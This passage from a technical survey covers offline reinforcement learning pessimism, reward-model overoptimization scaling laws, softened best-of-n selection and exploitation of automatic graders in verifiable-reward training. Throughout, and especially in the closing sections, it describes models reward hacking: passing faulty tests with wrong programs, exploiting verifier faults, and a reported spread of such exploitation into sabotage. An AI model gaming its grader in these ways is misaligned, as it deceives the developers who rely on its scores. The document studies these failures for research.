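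The first term favors actions with high estimated value, and the second favors the recorded action a. If a is the only recorded action in some state, and the estimated value rises by g for each unit of change in the action, the best choice is a + λg/2, so a steeper value estimate moves the policy further from the records. *Improving and Benchmarking Offline Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2023) explains that TD3+BC divides the values by their average size so that the balance between the terms doesn't depend on the units of the reward. *Revisiting the Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) calls TD3+BC a de facto standard baseline, and the 2026 textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* still presents it as a strong baseline.

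The squared term measures how different two actions are, not how rare an action is. If half the recorded drivers pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, this term alone favors driving straight into it.

Conservative Q-learning (CQL), from Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, changes the value estimates instead of restricting the policy. In one basic form, its loss is

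α · (average Q of the policy's actions − average Q of the recorded actions) + ½ · average of [Q(s, a) − target]²

The target is the quantity r + γQ(s′, a′) from before. The part multiplied by α lowers the values of actions that the policy prefers and raises those of actions in the records. For a single decision, setting the derivative of the loss to zero gives

Q(a) = (average recorded reward for a) − α[π(a)/ρ(a) − 1]

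where ρ is the recorded behavior. Averaged over the policy's actions, the deduction is α · χ²(π‖ρ). *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) points out this connection between CQL and chi-squared divergence.

In the complaints example, suppose the joke scores 9 and α is 0.01. The estimated value of always joking falls from 9 to about −1, while that of always giving a refund falls only from 6 to 5.9. Kumar and colleagues proved that, for tasks with many steps and under fairly mild conditions, CQL's estimate of a policy's value is no higher than the true value.

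### The guarantee and its dependence on coverage

Pessimism means valuing each policy at the low end of the values consistent with the data. *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (Jin, Yang and Wang, 2020) and *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* (Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) developed the theory behind it.

The central argument is short. Suppose the method subtracts a penalty b(π) from the estimated value of each policy, and b(π) is at least as large as the error in that estimate. The chosen policy π̂ is then at least as good as its penalized estimate. That estimate is at least as high as the one for any other policy π*, which in turn is at most 2b(π*) below the true value of π*. Therefore

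value of π̂ ≥ value of π* − 2b(π*)

The bound depends on the uncertainty about the good policy π*, but not about the chosen one. Without pessimism, it would also depend on the error in the chosen policy's estimate, which maximizing tends to make large.

A suitable penalty for the complaints example is two standard errors, or 8 divided by the square root of the number of records. The penalty is 0.27 for the apology, 0.80 for the refund and 8 for the joke. The joke now wins only if its one recorded score is above about 13, which happens about one time in 200.

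Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, measure how well the data cover a policy by its average density ratio:

C(π) = E_π[π(a)/ρ(a)] = 1 + χ²(π‖ρ)

C is 1 for the recorded behavior, about 10 for always giving a refund, and 1,000 for always joking. In the standard guarantees, the data needed to match a policy to a given accuracy grows in proportion to its C. A pessimistic agent does about as well as any policy that the data cover well, and never much worse than the recorded behavior.

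### Missing data and wrong rewards

These guarantees apply only to the recorded reward. Suppose the records also contained 300 complaints that clerks closed without replying, and a fault in the scoring software gave each of them a 9. With that many examples, the pessimistic penalty would be only 0.46, so the system would leave every complaint unanswered. Its estimate of the recorded score would be accurate, even though this isn't what the company wants.

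More data can make this worse. Suppose clerks close only one complaint in 100,000 without replying, but the company has a billion records. Those records contain 10,000 examples, so the penalty falls to 0.08 and the system again closes every complaint without replying. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 would do so for at most one complaint in 1,000, however many records there were. The pessimistic penalty shrinks as data accumulate because it depends on uncertainty, whereas the quantilizer's limit depends on how rare the behavior is.

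If no one in the records ever used an exploit, however, the data contain no evidence of its value, so a sufficiently pessimistic agent avoids it even if the reward function would have scored it highly.

### Good behavior from wrong rewards

In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) found that, despite this theoretical weakness, offline agents sometimes behave well when the reward is entirely wrong. They replaced the recorded rewards with zeros, random numbers, or the true rewards multiplied by −1. They trained about 16,000 agents in total using five algorithms.

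The table shows results for ATAC, an algorithm with provable pessimism, on data from simulated robots. Scores measure true performance, with 100 being roughly expert level. The "mixed" data come from many policies of different quality.

| Data | Recorded behavior | Behavior cloning | ATAC, true reward | ATAC, zero reward | ATAC, reversed reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium quality | 44 | 53 | 85 | 94 | 92 |
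| Hopper, mixed | 15 | 27 | 102 | 66 | 48 |
| Two-legged walker, medium quality | 62 | 68 | 87 | 77 | 73 |
| Half-cheetah, medium quality | 41 | 42 | 51 | 43 | 41 |

On the medium-quality Hopper data, agents trained with no reward information stayed upright for nearly the full 1,000 steps, while the recorded runs lasted 457 steps on average. Li and colleagues attribute this to a "survival instinct" in the agents combined with a helpful bias in the data. Pessimistic training assigns low value to anything outside the data, so the agent learns to remain in recorded situations for as long as it can. A Hopper run ends when the robot falls, so the long runs in the data are the ones where it stays up. Remaining within the data therefore means not falling, which is most of the task.

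Behavior cloning doesn't have this effect, because it copies each recorded action without regard to whether the run ended soon afterward.

Half-cheetah runs never end early in this simulator, so all the recorded runs have the same length. Without the bias toward good long runs, training with the wrong rewards performed about as well as imitation. A wrong reward can also lead to a policy that favors the worse of two recorded behaviors. On half-cheetah data that combined medium and expert runs, CQL scored 75 with the true reward and 42 with the reversed one.

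Li and colleagues proved that a sufficiently pessimistic agent performs nearly optimally if either the reward is correct or the data have a strong enough "positive bias". Data have this bias when every policy that stays within them and does nearly as well as possible on the wrong reward also does well on the true one. This is a strong assumption to make about safety, because it excludes the case of the unanswered complaints, where the records contain a bad behavior that the wrong reward favors.

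The experiments also gave the agents help that did not come from the reward. For Hopper and the walker, the researchers removed the final step of each fall from the data, so that falling counted as leaving the data. (With those steps removed, ATAC scored 88 on medium-quality Hopper data with the true reward, still below its 94 with zero reward.) The researchers also chose the strength of pessimism separately for each dataset and reward by testing which setting performed best on the true task, which a designer with only the wrong reward could not do.

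The choice of algorithm mattered too. On the medium-quality walker data, CQL scored 81 with the true reward but only 2 with zero reward. ATAC and another provably pessimistic algorithm, PSPI, were much more robust. With wrong rewards, they usually did at least about as well as behavior cloning in 15 robot-arm tasks. The researchers had modified those tasks to end an episode when the arm succeeded, which signaled to the agent that it could safely remain in a successful state.

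Li and colleagues tested safety more directly in 16 simulated navigation tasks, with correct rewards but no explicit safety objective. They deleted every recorded step that broke a safety rule and trained on the rest. In theory, an agent that stays within such data should be safe. By the reported averages, ATAC stayed within the safety limit in nine tasks, while the best specialized method for each task did so in seven. But in the four tasks that involved moving in a circle, ATAC's violations were about three to six times the limit. Deleting unsafe examples is a useful precaution, but a neural network agent trained on what remains can still enter unsafe states.

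The survival instinct can also work against the designer, because an agent trained on data with a harmful bias may keep to that bias even when the reward is right. Li and colleagues warn that relabeling the data with a better reward may not easily correct social biases. They also found that more varied data can make an agent more sensitive to a wrong reward, because it gives the agent more ways to stay within the data, some of them bad. This could matter for language models, which are trained on extremely varied web text.

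### Language models trained on fixed preferences

Developers often train language models on a fixed set of comparisons, in which people or other models have marked the better of two responses. The usual assumption, called the Bradley–Terry model, is that response a beats response b with probability σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). Direct preference optimization (DPO) learns from such comparisons without a separate reward model. It rearranges the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, so that r(a) equals β ln[π(a)/ρ(a)] plus a constant. For a preferred response a₊ and a rejected one a₋, the loss is

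−ln σ(β ln[π(a₊)/ρ(a₊)] − β ln[π(a₋)/ρ(a₋)])

DPO can raise the probability of responses that nobody compared, even though its formula comes from a KL penalty. *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with three responses and one comparison, in which a beat b.

| Response | True reward | Reference policy | A possible result of DPO | With a supervised loss |
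|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 0.45 | 0.5 | 1 |
| b | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0 | 0 |
| c | 0 | 0.10 | 0.5 | 0 |

The DPO loss is lowest when b has probability zero, but it doesn't determine how to divide the remaining probability between a and c. In the fourth column, the average true reward falls from 0.675 under the reference policy to 0.5, even though the label was correct.

Liu and colleagues first frame their remedy as a game against an adversary. For each policy, the adversary picks a reward model that makes the policy look bad compared with a set of baseline responses, but is penalized for disagreeing with the preference labels. The method chooses the policy with the best worst case. Responses like c do badly because the adversary can give them a low reward without contradicting any label.

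Liu and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, playing this game is equivalent to minimizing

DPO loss − ηβ ln π(a₊)

where η sets the adversary's influence and the preferred responses serve as the baseline. The second term is the ordinary supervised loss for imitating those responses. For the original game, they proved that the shortfall against any policy the comparisons cover well shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of comparisons.

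They tested the combined loss on two models of about 7 billion parameters. GPT-4 preferred the results to those of plain DPO in 56 percent of comparisons for one model and 54 percent for the other. With only 150 prompts for each model, differences this small could be due to chance. Scores on two public benchmarks also improved slightly, and the preferred responses kept a higher probability during training, as the theory predicts. One of the two reference models had been trained on about 200,000 dialogues written by GPT-3.5-turbo, so in that case the method kept the model close to another AI system as much as to people.

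Huang and colleagues found that the equivalence between the adversarial game and the supervised loss requires the set of possible reward models to be convex, or nearly so, which neural networks don't generally satisfy. They constructed a case where the game's guarantee holds but the supervised loss can fail. The two candidate policies in that case assign identical probabilities to the responses in the data, so imitating the data can't distinguish them.

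Their own method, chi-squared preference optimization (χPO), replaces ln[π(a)/ρ(a)] in the DPO loss with

π(a)/ρ(a) + ln[π(a)/ρ(a)]

and clips extreme values. This corresponds to a penalty that combines chi-squared and KL divergence. Suppose the learned reward has a typical error of ε on responses from the reference policy. Its error in valuing another policy π is then at most about ε√C(π), where C is the coverage measure from before. Subtracting a penalty of βC(π) leaves at most

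ε√C − βC ≤ ε²/(4β)

The right side doesn't depend on the policy, so no policy can gain much by moving to responses that the reward model overrates. A KL penalty can't ensure this, because a policy with a modest KL divergence can have a very large C.

In a simplified version of an example from Huang and colleagues, the reference policy gives a decent answer worth 0.5 half the time and a bad answer worth 0 once in 2,000 times. None of the comparisons happens to include the bad answer. The learned reward is wrongly 1 for the bad answer, correctly 0.5 for the decent one, and 0 for everything else. With β = 0.05, the KL formula behind DPO gives the bad answer a probability of about 96 percent, while the formula behind χPO gives it about 0.5 percent.

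Huang and colleagues proved that the shortfall of χPO against any policy π* is at most proportional to √(C(π*)/n) for n comparisons, if β suits that policy. The constant of proportionality grows exponentially with the range of the true reward. The proof also assumes that people's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model and that the language model can represent the best policy. Huang and colleagues also proved that no offline method can have a guarantee of this kind when preferences don't follow any single reward, as when people prefer a to b, b to c and c to a.

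They compared the two methods by training a 1-billion-parameter model to summarize Reddit posts. GPT-4o judged the summaries against a baseline, and the table shows how often each method won.

| β | Passes through the data | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
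| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

The methods did about equally well at the usual setting for DPO (first row). χPO did better with longer training or a weaker penalty, where DPO deteriorated badly. This is good evidence that χPO is less sensitive to poor settings, but the researchers call the experiments preliminary, and they tested only one small model on one task.

In both preference methods, the reward is uncertain because there are too few comparisons. If labelers consistently prefer long answers, or summaries that copy the source, the comparisons support that preference and pessimism doesn't correct it. In Liu and colleagues' method, the adversary's penalty for contradicting the labels grows as the number of labels increases relative to the adversary's influence. The worst-case method for correlated proxies that Liu, Sun and Zheng published in 2026 addresses a wrong reward more directly,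 because its adversary can assign rewards that differ from the proxy's even on familiar behavior. But the designer has to know how far to trust the proxy, and can't learn that from the preference data alone.

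## How soon does optimizing a learned reward model do harm?

The guarantees for preference methods depend on quantities such as coverage and reward error, which developers can seldom measure. To find the point where the true reward starts to fall, researchers have to optimize a reward model and check the results against a better judge. Human judges are too expensive for so many checks, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a large reward model instead in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Many later studies have copied this design.

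### An experiment with a stand-in for people

Gao and colleagues used the prompts and human demonstrations from InstructGPT. They defined the true reward with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters, which labeled the better response in 100,000 pairs. They trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these comparisons, then optimized a language model of 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy, using either PPO or best-of-n. They set the KL penalty to zero except when testing its effect.

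With both methods, the true reward first rose and later fell, while the proxy reward kept rising. One test prompt asked what is full of holes but still holds water. Among 10 answers, a 12-million-parameter proxy gave "A sponge" the highest score. Among 100, it gave the highest score to a sentence about tornadoes. The proxy score of the top answer rose from 0.23 to 0.90, but its true (gold) score fell from 0.48 to −0.34.

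The best of 30,000 answers described a pothole, and the gold model scored it 0.55, higher than the answer about the sponge. The gold model also makes mistakes, but the experiment treats its ratings as the truth. Gao and colleagues name this as their main limitation, because the design can't detect harm from a gap between the gold ratings and what people want.

### Where the true reward peaks

The researchers found that simple formulas in d, the square root of the KL divergence from the reference policy, fit the true reward well. The reward starts at zero and is measured in standard deviations of the gold score. The formulas' coefficients, A and B, are positive and fitted separately for each method and reward model.

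| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| True reward | d(A − B·d) | d(A − B ln d) |
| Value of d at the peak | A/(2B) | e^(A/B − 1) |
| True reward at the peak | A²/(4B) | B · e^(A/B − 1) |
| Divergence at which the whole gain is lost | 4 times that at the peak | about 7.4 times that at the peak |

Each curve peaks where its slope is zero. The slope is A − 2B·d for best-of-n and A − B ln d − B for reinforcement learning.

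If A = 1 and B = 0.2 for best-of-n, the true reward peaks at d = 2.5, a divergence of 6.25 nats, with a gain of 1.25 standard deviations. Reaching that divergence takes about 1,400 draws, by the formula for best-of-n. With 60,000 draws the gain falls to 1.16, and losing all of it would take about 200 billion. If A = 1 and B = 0.4 for reinforcement learning, the true reward peaks at 20 nats with a gain of 1.79, and the gain falls to zero at 148 nats.

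Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing data for up to 1,000 draws, about 6 nats, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000 draws, about 10 nats. The formula for reinforcement learning is less reliable. Its slope is infinite at d = 0, so it probably fails when d is very small.

Larger proxies had a smaller B, which puts the peak higher and further out. More preference data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Repeating the same data four times didn't help.

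Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in true reward mainly to extremal Goodhart. Independent, normally distributed errors in the proxy could not have caused it, because optimization would then still have raised the true reward.

They also used the formula to estimate how much it would help to collect fresh comparisons and retrain the reward model during optimization. With k equal rounds, the predicted gain at a given d increases by B·d·ln k. In the reinforcement learning example, four rounds would raise the gain at 20 nats from 1.79 to about 4.3. This estimate assumes that A and B stay the same in every round and that the distances add up. The researchers did not test it.

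### What the KL penalty did

Gao and colleagues tested several strengths of KL penalty, with a policy and a proxy of 1.2 billion parameters each. A stronger penalty made the divergence level off earlier. But at any given divergence, the true reward was about the same with or without the penalty. The penalty therefore acted like early stopping, because training without it and halting at the same divergence would have given about the same true reward.

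The penalty raised the proxy reward at a given divergence, so it widened the gap between the two scores. PPO's own limit on each update also slowed the growth of the divergence, and it seemed to cause less overoptimization than the explicit penalty. The researchers could not explain why. They mostly used default hyperparameters, the training settings that developers choose by hand, and they warn that the result on the KL penalty could be particularly sensitive to these settings.

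Early stopping still helps if the developer knows where to stop. But the number of nats of KL divergence that is safe for one method doesn't carry over to another. Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n, both to reach peak performance and to do damage afterward. Best-of-n's divergence grows only with the logarithm of n. In reinforcement learning, each update builds on the last, and without a penalty on divergence, it grew roughly with the square of the number of steps.

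The two methods looked more alike when Gao and colleagues plotted the true reward against the proxy reward, although reinforcement learning reached a higher peak. Some changes to a policy increase KL divergence without affecting either reward, while a well-aimed change can alter behavior substantially with little divergence. They conclude that KL divergence should not be used to compare how much different methods have optimized.

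### Preference training without a separate reward model

DPO and similar methods overoptimize even though they have no separate reward model to exploit. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using about 92,000 comparisons. They tested DPO and two related methods with different loss functions, IPO and SLiC, each at seven penalty strengths. They used GPT-4 to compare the models' summaries with those in the dataset.

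For all three methods, the share of comparisons won rose with divergence and then fell. Many runs did best a quarter of the way through a single pass over the data, then got worse as the divergence kept growing. The 1-billion-parameter model showed signs of overoptimization almost immediately. IPO limited the divergence better than the other two methods, and at 6.9 billion parameters its share of wins declined little or not at all.

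Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fit these results well, with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. But a quadratic in d, the form of their best-of-n law, fit about equally well. The data are therefore stronger evidence for a rise and then a fall as d increases than for either formula.

A small KL budget didn't ensure that the changes made in training improved quality. Rafailov and colleagues measured how well the length of a response predicted the change in its log-probability. Length predicted more of the change in smaller models and, at every model size, under smaller KL budgets. They hypothesize that a model with little capacity or a small KL budget learns the simplest feature that separates preferred responses from rejected ones. Length is such a feature in this dataset.

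Adding a length correction to the training objective did not stop the 2.8-billion-parameter model from overoptimizing. The corrected model may have overoptimized more than the uncorrected one, and it did worse at small divergences. The models could also go wrong in ways unrelated to length, such as favoring responses that were not in the comparison data.

### Larger reward models and more data

The same rise and fall appears with newer models, and better reward models still help. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) repeated the 2022 design with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. They asked how large a KL budget a given amount of preference data can support.

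In their theoretical model, the true rewards of responses are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. With a KL budget of K nats and M comparisons, no policy can gain more than

σ · √(2 · min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

where p is the fraction of all responses that suit a given prompt. The first limit reflects the fact that a budget of K nats pays for picking roughly the best of e^K responses. The second comes from the data. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, about 2pM of them suitable, and the data contain no information about any others. Once K exceeds this logarithm, further divergence can't raise the ceiling. Doubling the data therefore adds only about 0.7 nats to the useful budget.

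To test this, Aouad and colleagues trained proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and chose among up to 8,192 responses per prompt. The highest true reward rose in line with the square root of ln M, even when random noise changed a third of the preference labels. For the smallest proxy, this curve explained 99.2 percent of the variation and a plain logarithm explained 99.0 percent, so the slow growth is better established than the square root. They also got similar results when they reweighted the sampled responses using the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, but they did not train any policies.

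A reward model's accuracy on a fixed test is a poor guide to how well it withstands optimization. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained language models of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters to judge pairs of stories. Some judges gave only a verdict, and others reasoned in writing first. The reasoning judges agreed more often with a gold model of 32 billion parameters. But when the judges supplied the preferences for training a story-writing model, the verdict-only judges produced the higher peak in seven of eight settings.

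In another test, a reasoning judge that was 79.2 percent accurate trained a better writer than a later version of the same judge that was 82.3 percent accurate. Larger judges did help, even when they were larger than the writer they trained. *Scaling Evaluation-time Compute with Reasoning Models as Evaluators* (2025) reports a matching result for selection, where weaker evaluators became more likely to pick overrated responses as the number of candidates grew from 16 to 64.

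The ranking of Raychev and colleagues' judges depends heavily on the gold model. Like the judges that did best, the gold model gave verdicts without reasoning, so it may share their preferences. When a different model compared 80 pairs of stories, it preferred the story from the verdict-only side 42 times, which is no clear advantage. In one setting, 94 percent of the stories from the highest-rated checkpoint began with the same line, which a human reader would probably have noticed.

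### Findings that remain unsettled

Gao and colleagues found that a 6-billion-parameter policy peaked at almost the same KL divergence as one with 1.2 billion. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) notes that this evidence covers only two policy sizes. Later results are mixed. Rafailov and colleagues' smallest models overoptimized most, but in DPO the policy also serves as the reward model, so a change in size affects both. With Raychev and colleagues' reasoning judges, the 8-billion-parameter writer peaked at about step 130, the 4-billion one at about step 320 and the smaller ones near the end of training, at about step 460. Steps measure training time rather than divergence, so this doesn't contradict Gao and colleagues' 2022 result, but it does mean that a stopping point found on a small model may come too late for a large one.

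Sources also disagree about the KL penalty. The book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) states that a stronger penalty reduces overoptimization at a given divergence but requires more training steps. Gao and colleagues observed the opposite. The success of periodic reference resets suggested that the path of training matters, and a further test in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* supports this. In that test, lowering the penalty in stages to match the theoretical optimum of each reset worked better than a fixed penalty but not as well as the resets.

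A weaker penalty can also be the better choice. Raychev and colleagues tried five penalty strengths with a verdict-only judge, and the weakest gave the highest true reward. With the strongest penalty, true reward peaked at 357 on the Elo scale, which is used to rate chess players, and the recorded divergence was 0.06. With the weakest, it peaked at 1,122, and the divergence was 0.89. These are smoothed values from one experiment, and the researchers say they don't establish a safe threshold.

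These results may be mixed because distance from the reference is only a rough measure of whether the reward model can score the new responses accurately. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) describes a method that keeps the policy's responses similar to the reward model's training data. This method avoided overoptimization at larger KL divergences than those at which a KL penalty failed. Because a KL limit leaves the reward model's errors in place, *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) proposes correcting the reward itself.

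### Less greedy selection

Best-of-n has a single setting, n, which controls both how widely the system searches and how heavily it relies on the proxy. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) shows how this setting affects the proxy's error. Best-of-n makes no response more than n times as likely as it was under the reference policy, so selection can raise the proxy's mean squared error by at most a factor of n, and its root-mean-square error by at most √n. If the root-mean-square error is 0.01 under the reference policy, on a scale from 0 to 1, it could reach 0.1 after selection with n = 100 and 0.9 with n = 8,192. The paper also proves that in some tasks the loss grows at about this rate.

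Their alternative separates the amount of search from the amount of trust:

1. Draw many responses from the reference policy and score them with the proxy.
2. Find the threshold λ at which the average of max(0, score − λ)/β over these responses is 1.
3. Go through sampled responses one at a time, accepting each with a probability proportional to how far its score exceeds λ, and return the first one accepted.

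This approximates the best policy under a chi-squared penalty of strength β. For example, if scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and β is 0.02, the threshold is 0.8, and the top-scoring response becomes only 10 times as likely as under the reference. Drawing more samples doesn't raise that cap, and the cap gives the same bound on expected harm as a quantilizer with q = 0.1.

Huang and colleagues tested both methods on school mathematics problems, using four reward models. The reference was Phi-3-Mini, a small language model. The table shows the percentage change in accuracy relative to the reference.

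| Size of reward model | Best of 8,192 | Chi-squared selection |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 billion | −5.6 | +0.9 |
| 2 billion | +4.1 | +5.6 |
| 3 billion | +12.1 | +12.0 |
| 7 billion | +13.1 | +12.4 |

The margins of error are about 1 point. The softer selection clearly helped with the weakest reward model, where best-of-n made the answers worse than no selection, but it made little difference with the two largest reward models. The figures also use the best value of β, which a developer would have to find.

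Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, studied two other ways to soften best-of-n. Soft best-of-n draws n responses and picks one with probability proportional to exp(λ · score). Setting λ = 0 gives the reference policy, and a very large λ gives ordinary best-of-n. Best-of-Poisson picks the highest-scoring response from a random number of candidates. When scores are uniformly distributed, it comes within 0.007 nats of the lowest KL divergence possible for the same proxy reward. The true reward under Best-of-Poisson still rose and then fell in their experiments, so using KL divergence efficiently does not prevent overoptimization.

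Their tuning method, HedgeTune, looks for the setting at which the true reward stops rising. It relies on a theorem that the true reward has at most one turning point as selection gets stronger. The theorem is too strong as stated, because it allows any bounded true reward. One counterexample is a true reward that is 1 for responses between the 50th and 90th percentiles of the proxy score and for the top 0.01 percent, and 0 for all others. Its average under best-of-n is 0.40 for one draw, 0.60 for three, 0.01 for 50 and nearly 1 for 100,000, so it has two turning points. For best-of-n, the conclusion holds if the true reward changes direction at most once as the proxy score rises.

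In a simulation with 60,000 responses, Khalaf and colleagues made the proxy wrong only for the top 5 percent, where higher scores meant lower quality. Soft best-of-n with a tuned λ got about 10 percent more true reward than ordinary best-of-n once n reached about 50. They also trained small proxies on up to 80,000 comparisons, some with a quarter of the labels wrong. When these proxies led to overoptimization, tuning let each method stop where true reward peaked. If a proxy was misleading from the start, the best setting was λ = 0, which ignores the proxy.

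HedgeTune needs a sample of responses whose true reward has been scored by people or by a stronger, more expensive model. It maximizes an average over that sample, so a disastrous response too rare to appear there has no effect on the setting it chooses.

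## Do KL penalties stop models from exploiting automatic graders?

In mathematics and programming, developers can often replace a learned reward model with an automatic check, such as an answer key or a set of tests. They call training on such checks reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The check, or verifier, usually gives a response 1 point if it passes and 0 if it fails.

Verifiers make mistakes too. A program can pass every test and still fail on inputs the tests leave out, and a solution can reach the right number through invalid reasoning. Training rewards these accepted errors as much as correct solutions. A KL penalty can limit how common they become, but it does not itself favor correct solutions over accepted errors.

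Learning to exploit a verifier may also affect how a model behaves elsewhere. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, 2025) found that models that learned to exploit Anthropic's coding environments also misbehaved in unrelated tests. According to the summary in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* (2026), the misbehavior included sabotage and cooperation with malicious actors.

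### Answers with equal rewards keep their odds

When a policy is optimal under a KL penalty, any two responses with equal rewards have the same relative probability as in the reference model. All responses that pass the verifier get the same reward, so their proportions relative to each other stay the same whatever the penalty weight β.

Suppose a fraction A of the reference policy's answers to some problem pass. Under the best policy, the fraction that pass is

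A · e^(1/β) / (1 − A + A · e^(1/β))

and the share of passing answers that are wrong stays the same. For example, suppose the reference policy writes a correct program 8 percent of the time, a wrong program that passes the tests 2 percent of the time, and a program that fails them 90 percent of the time.

| Policy | Correct | Wrong but passes | Fails | Wrong share of passing programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
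| Reference | 8% | 2% | 90% | 20% |
| Best, β = 1 | 18.6% | 4.6% | 76.8% | 20% |
| Best, β = 0.5 | 36.1% | 9.0% | 54.9% | 20% |
| Best, β = 0.1 | 80.0% | 20.0% | 0.04% | 20% |

Correct programs and wrong programs that pass both become ten times as common. At the optimum, training can at most discard the failing programs, so the KL divergence on this problem never exceeds ln 10, or about 2.3 nats.

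This trade is good if an accepted error only wastes someone's time, but bad if the error does damage or is the only way to pass. Suppose the model can't solve a problem, but one in a million of its answers passes by exploiting a fault in the verifier. As with the wiped records, the best policy uses the exploit in more than 99 percent of answers at β = 0.05, but the share falls to 2 percent at β = 0.1 and to about one in 6,700 at β = 0.2.

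A KL penalty can keep an exploit rare if β is well above 1/ln(1/p), where p is the exploit's probability under the reference policy. If p is one in a million, that threshold is about 0.07. But a penalty this strong also limits legitimate improvement, because correct answers that are equally rare under the reference policy become just as hard to reach.

The equal-reward result applies to each problem separately. Across a set of problems, the share of passing answers that are wrong can rise even if it stays constant on each problem. Suppose 90 percent of the reference policy's answers to an easy problem pass, all of them correct, while 1 percent of its answers to a hard problem pass, half of them wrong. If both problems are equally common, about 0.5 percent of all passing answers are wrong. At β = 0.1, nearly every answer to both problems passes, and about 25 percent of the passing answers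 are wrong. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, point out that earlier research reported this pooled share, whose rise can look like evidence that training favors exploits when training has only made answers to hard problems pass more often.

Real training changes the model's parameters in small steps, often with a weak penalty or none, so its results don't exactly match the formula for the optimum. Li and colleagues show that ordinary gradient steps favor whichever accepted answer is already more common, and *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) derives the same effect in a simple case. In the example above, suppose the model has only three possible answers, each with its own adjustable parameter, and trains without a penalty. By the time 99 percent of its answers pass, the wrong program's share of passing answers has fallen from 20 percent to about 1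 percent. If the correct and wrong programs swapped starting probabilities, that share would instead rise from 80 percent to about 99 percent.

### Are exploits inherited or amplified?

Researchers disagree about whether, in practice, training favors errors that the grader accepts. Some think a trained model makes the accepted errors that its reference policy already made, in about the same proportion.

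The best evidence for inheritance comes from *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026), in which Zhang trained code models on MBPP, a collection of short programming tasks. One set of runs used the original verifier, which has about three tests per task, and the other used roughly a hundred automatically generated tests per task instead. If training amplified the errors that the tests accept, the models trained on the weaker tests should have performed worse.

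After 400 steps, the pass rate on held-out tasks was only 0.20 percentage points higher with training on the stronger tests than on the weaker ones (90 percent confidence interval −0.42 to 0.74). This gap was well within the 1.5-point margin Zhang had set before the experiment. The amount of rewarded error under the weaker tests stayed flat throughout training, and both sets of runs improved on the starting model. The comparison is imperfect because the stronger and original test sets had no tests in common on 313 of 378 tasks, so a program could pass the stronger tests and still fail an original one.

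Random mistakes by the verifier also seem fairly harmless. Li and colleagues cite Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), who found that with noise in up to 20 percent of verdicts, validation reward stayed within one point of the level reached with a clean verifier. But a model can't learn to exploit mistakes that follow no pattern, so this is weak evidence about systematic faults.

Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Countdown-Code*, provide evidence for amplification. They fine-tuned models on examples from another model, some of which exploited the verifier, and then trained them with GRPO. The training reward combined the flawed proxy with a small reward for formatting, and they used the true reward only for evaluation. All the models with 7 or 8 billion parameters learned to exploit the proxy except Llama3.1-8B, whose rate of exploitation stayed near zero throughout. Khalifa and colleagues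 conclude that susceptibility depends on a complex mix of a model's capacity, architecture and pretraining data.

These findings don't directly contradict each other. Exploits can become much more common overall while their share of passing answers on each problem stays the same, as in the example of the easy and hard problems. The share of exploits among passing answers at the start of training may also matter. Moya and colleagues simulated a simple learner with a verifier that initially accepted two-thirds of its answers. When 10 percent of the accepted answers were wrong, the learner's correctness rose along with its reward. When 30 percent were wrong, correctness rose and then fell, and when 50 percent were wrong, it fell from the start.

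### One mistake shared by many problems

Li and colleagues studied what determines which of the two outcomes occurs, using a setting small enough to calculate every probability exactly. They used a language model with about 100,000 parameters to multiply two numbers from 2 to 9, which gives 64 problems. Each answer is one of 100 two-digit strings. For each problem, the verifier accepts the correct answer and one particular wrong answer.

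The researchers varied how many problems shared the same wrong answer that the verifier would accept. At one extreme, each of the 64 problems had its own accepted wrong answer. At the other, the verifier accepted the same wrong answer, such as 37, on every problem. An audit that only counted the verifier's faults would have found the same number in both cases.

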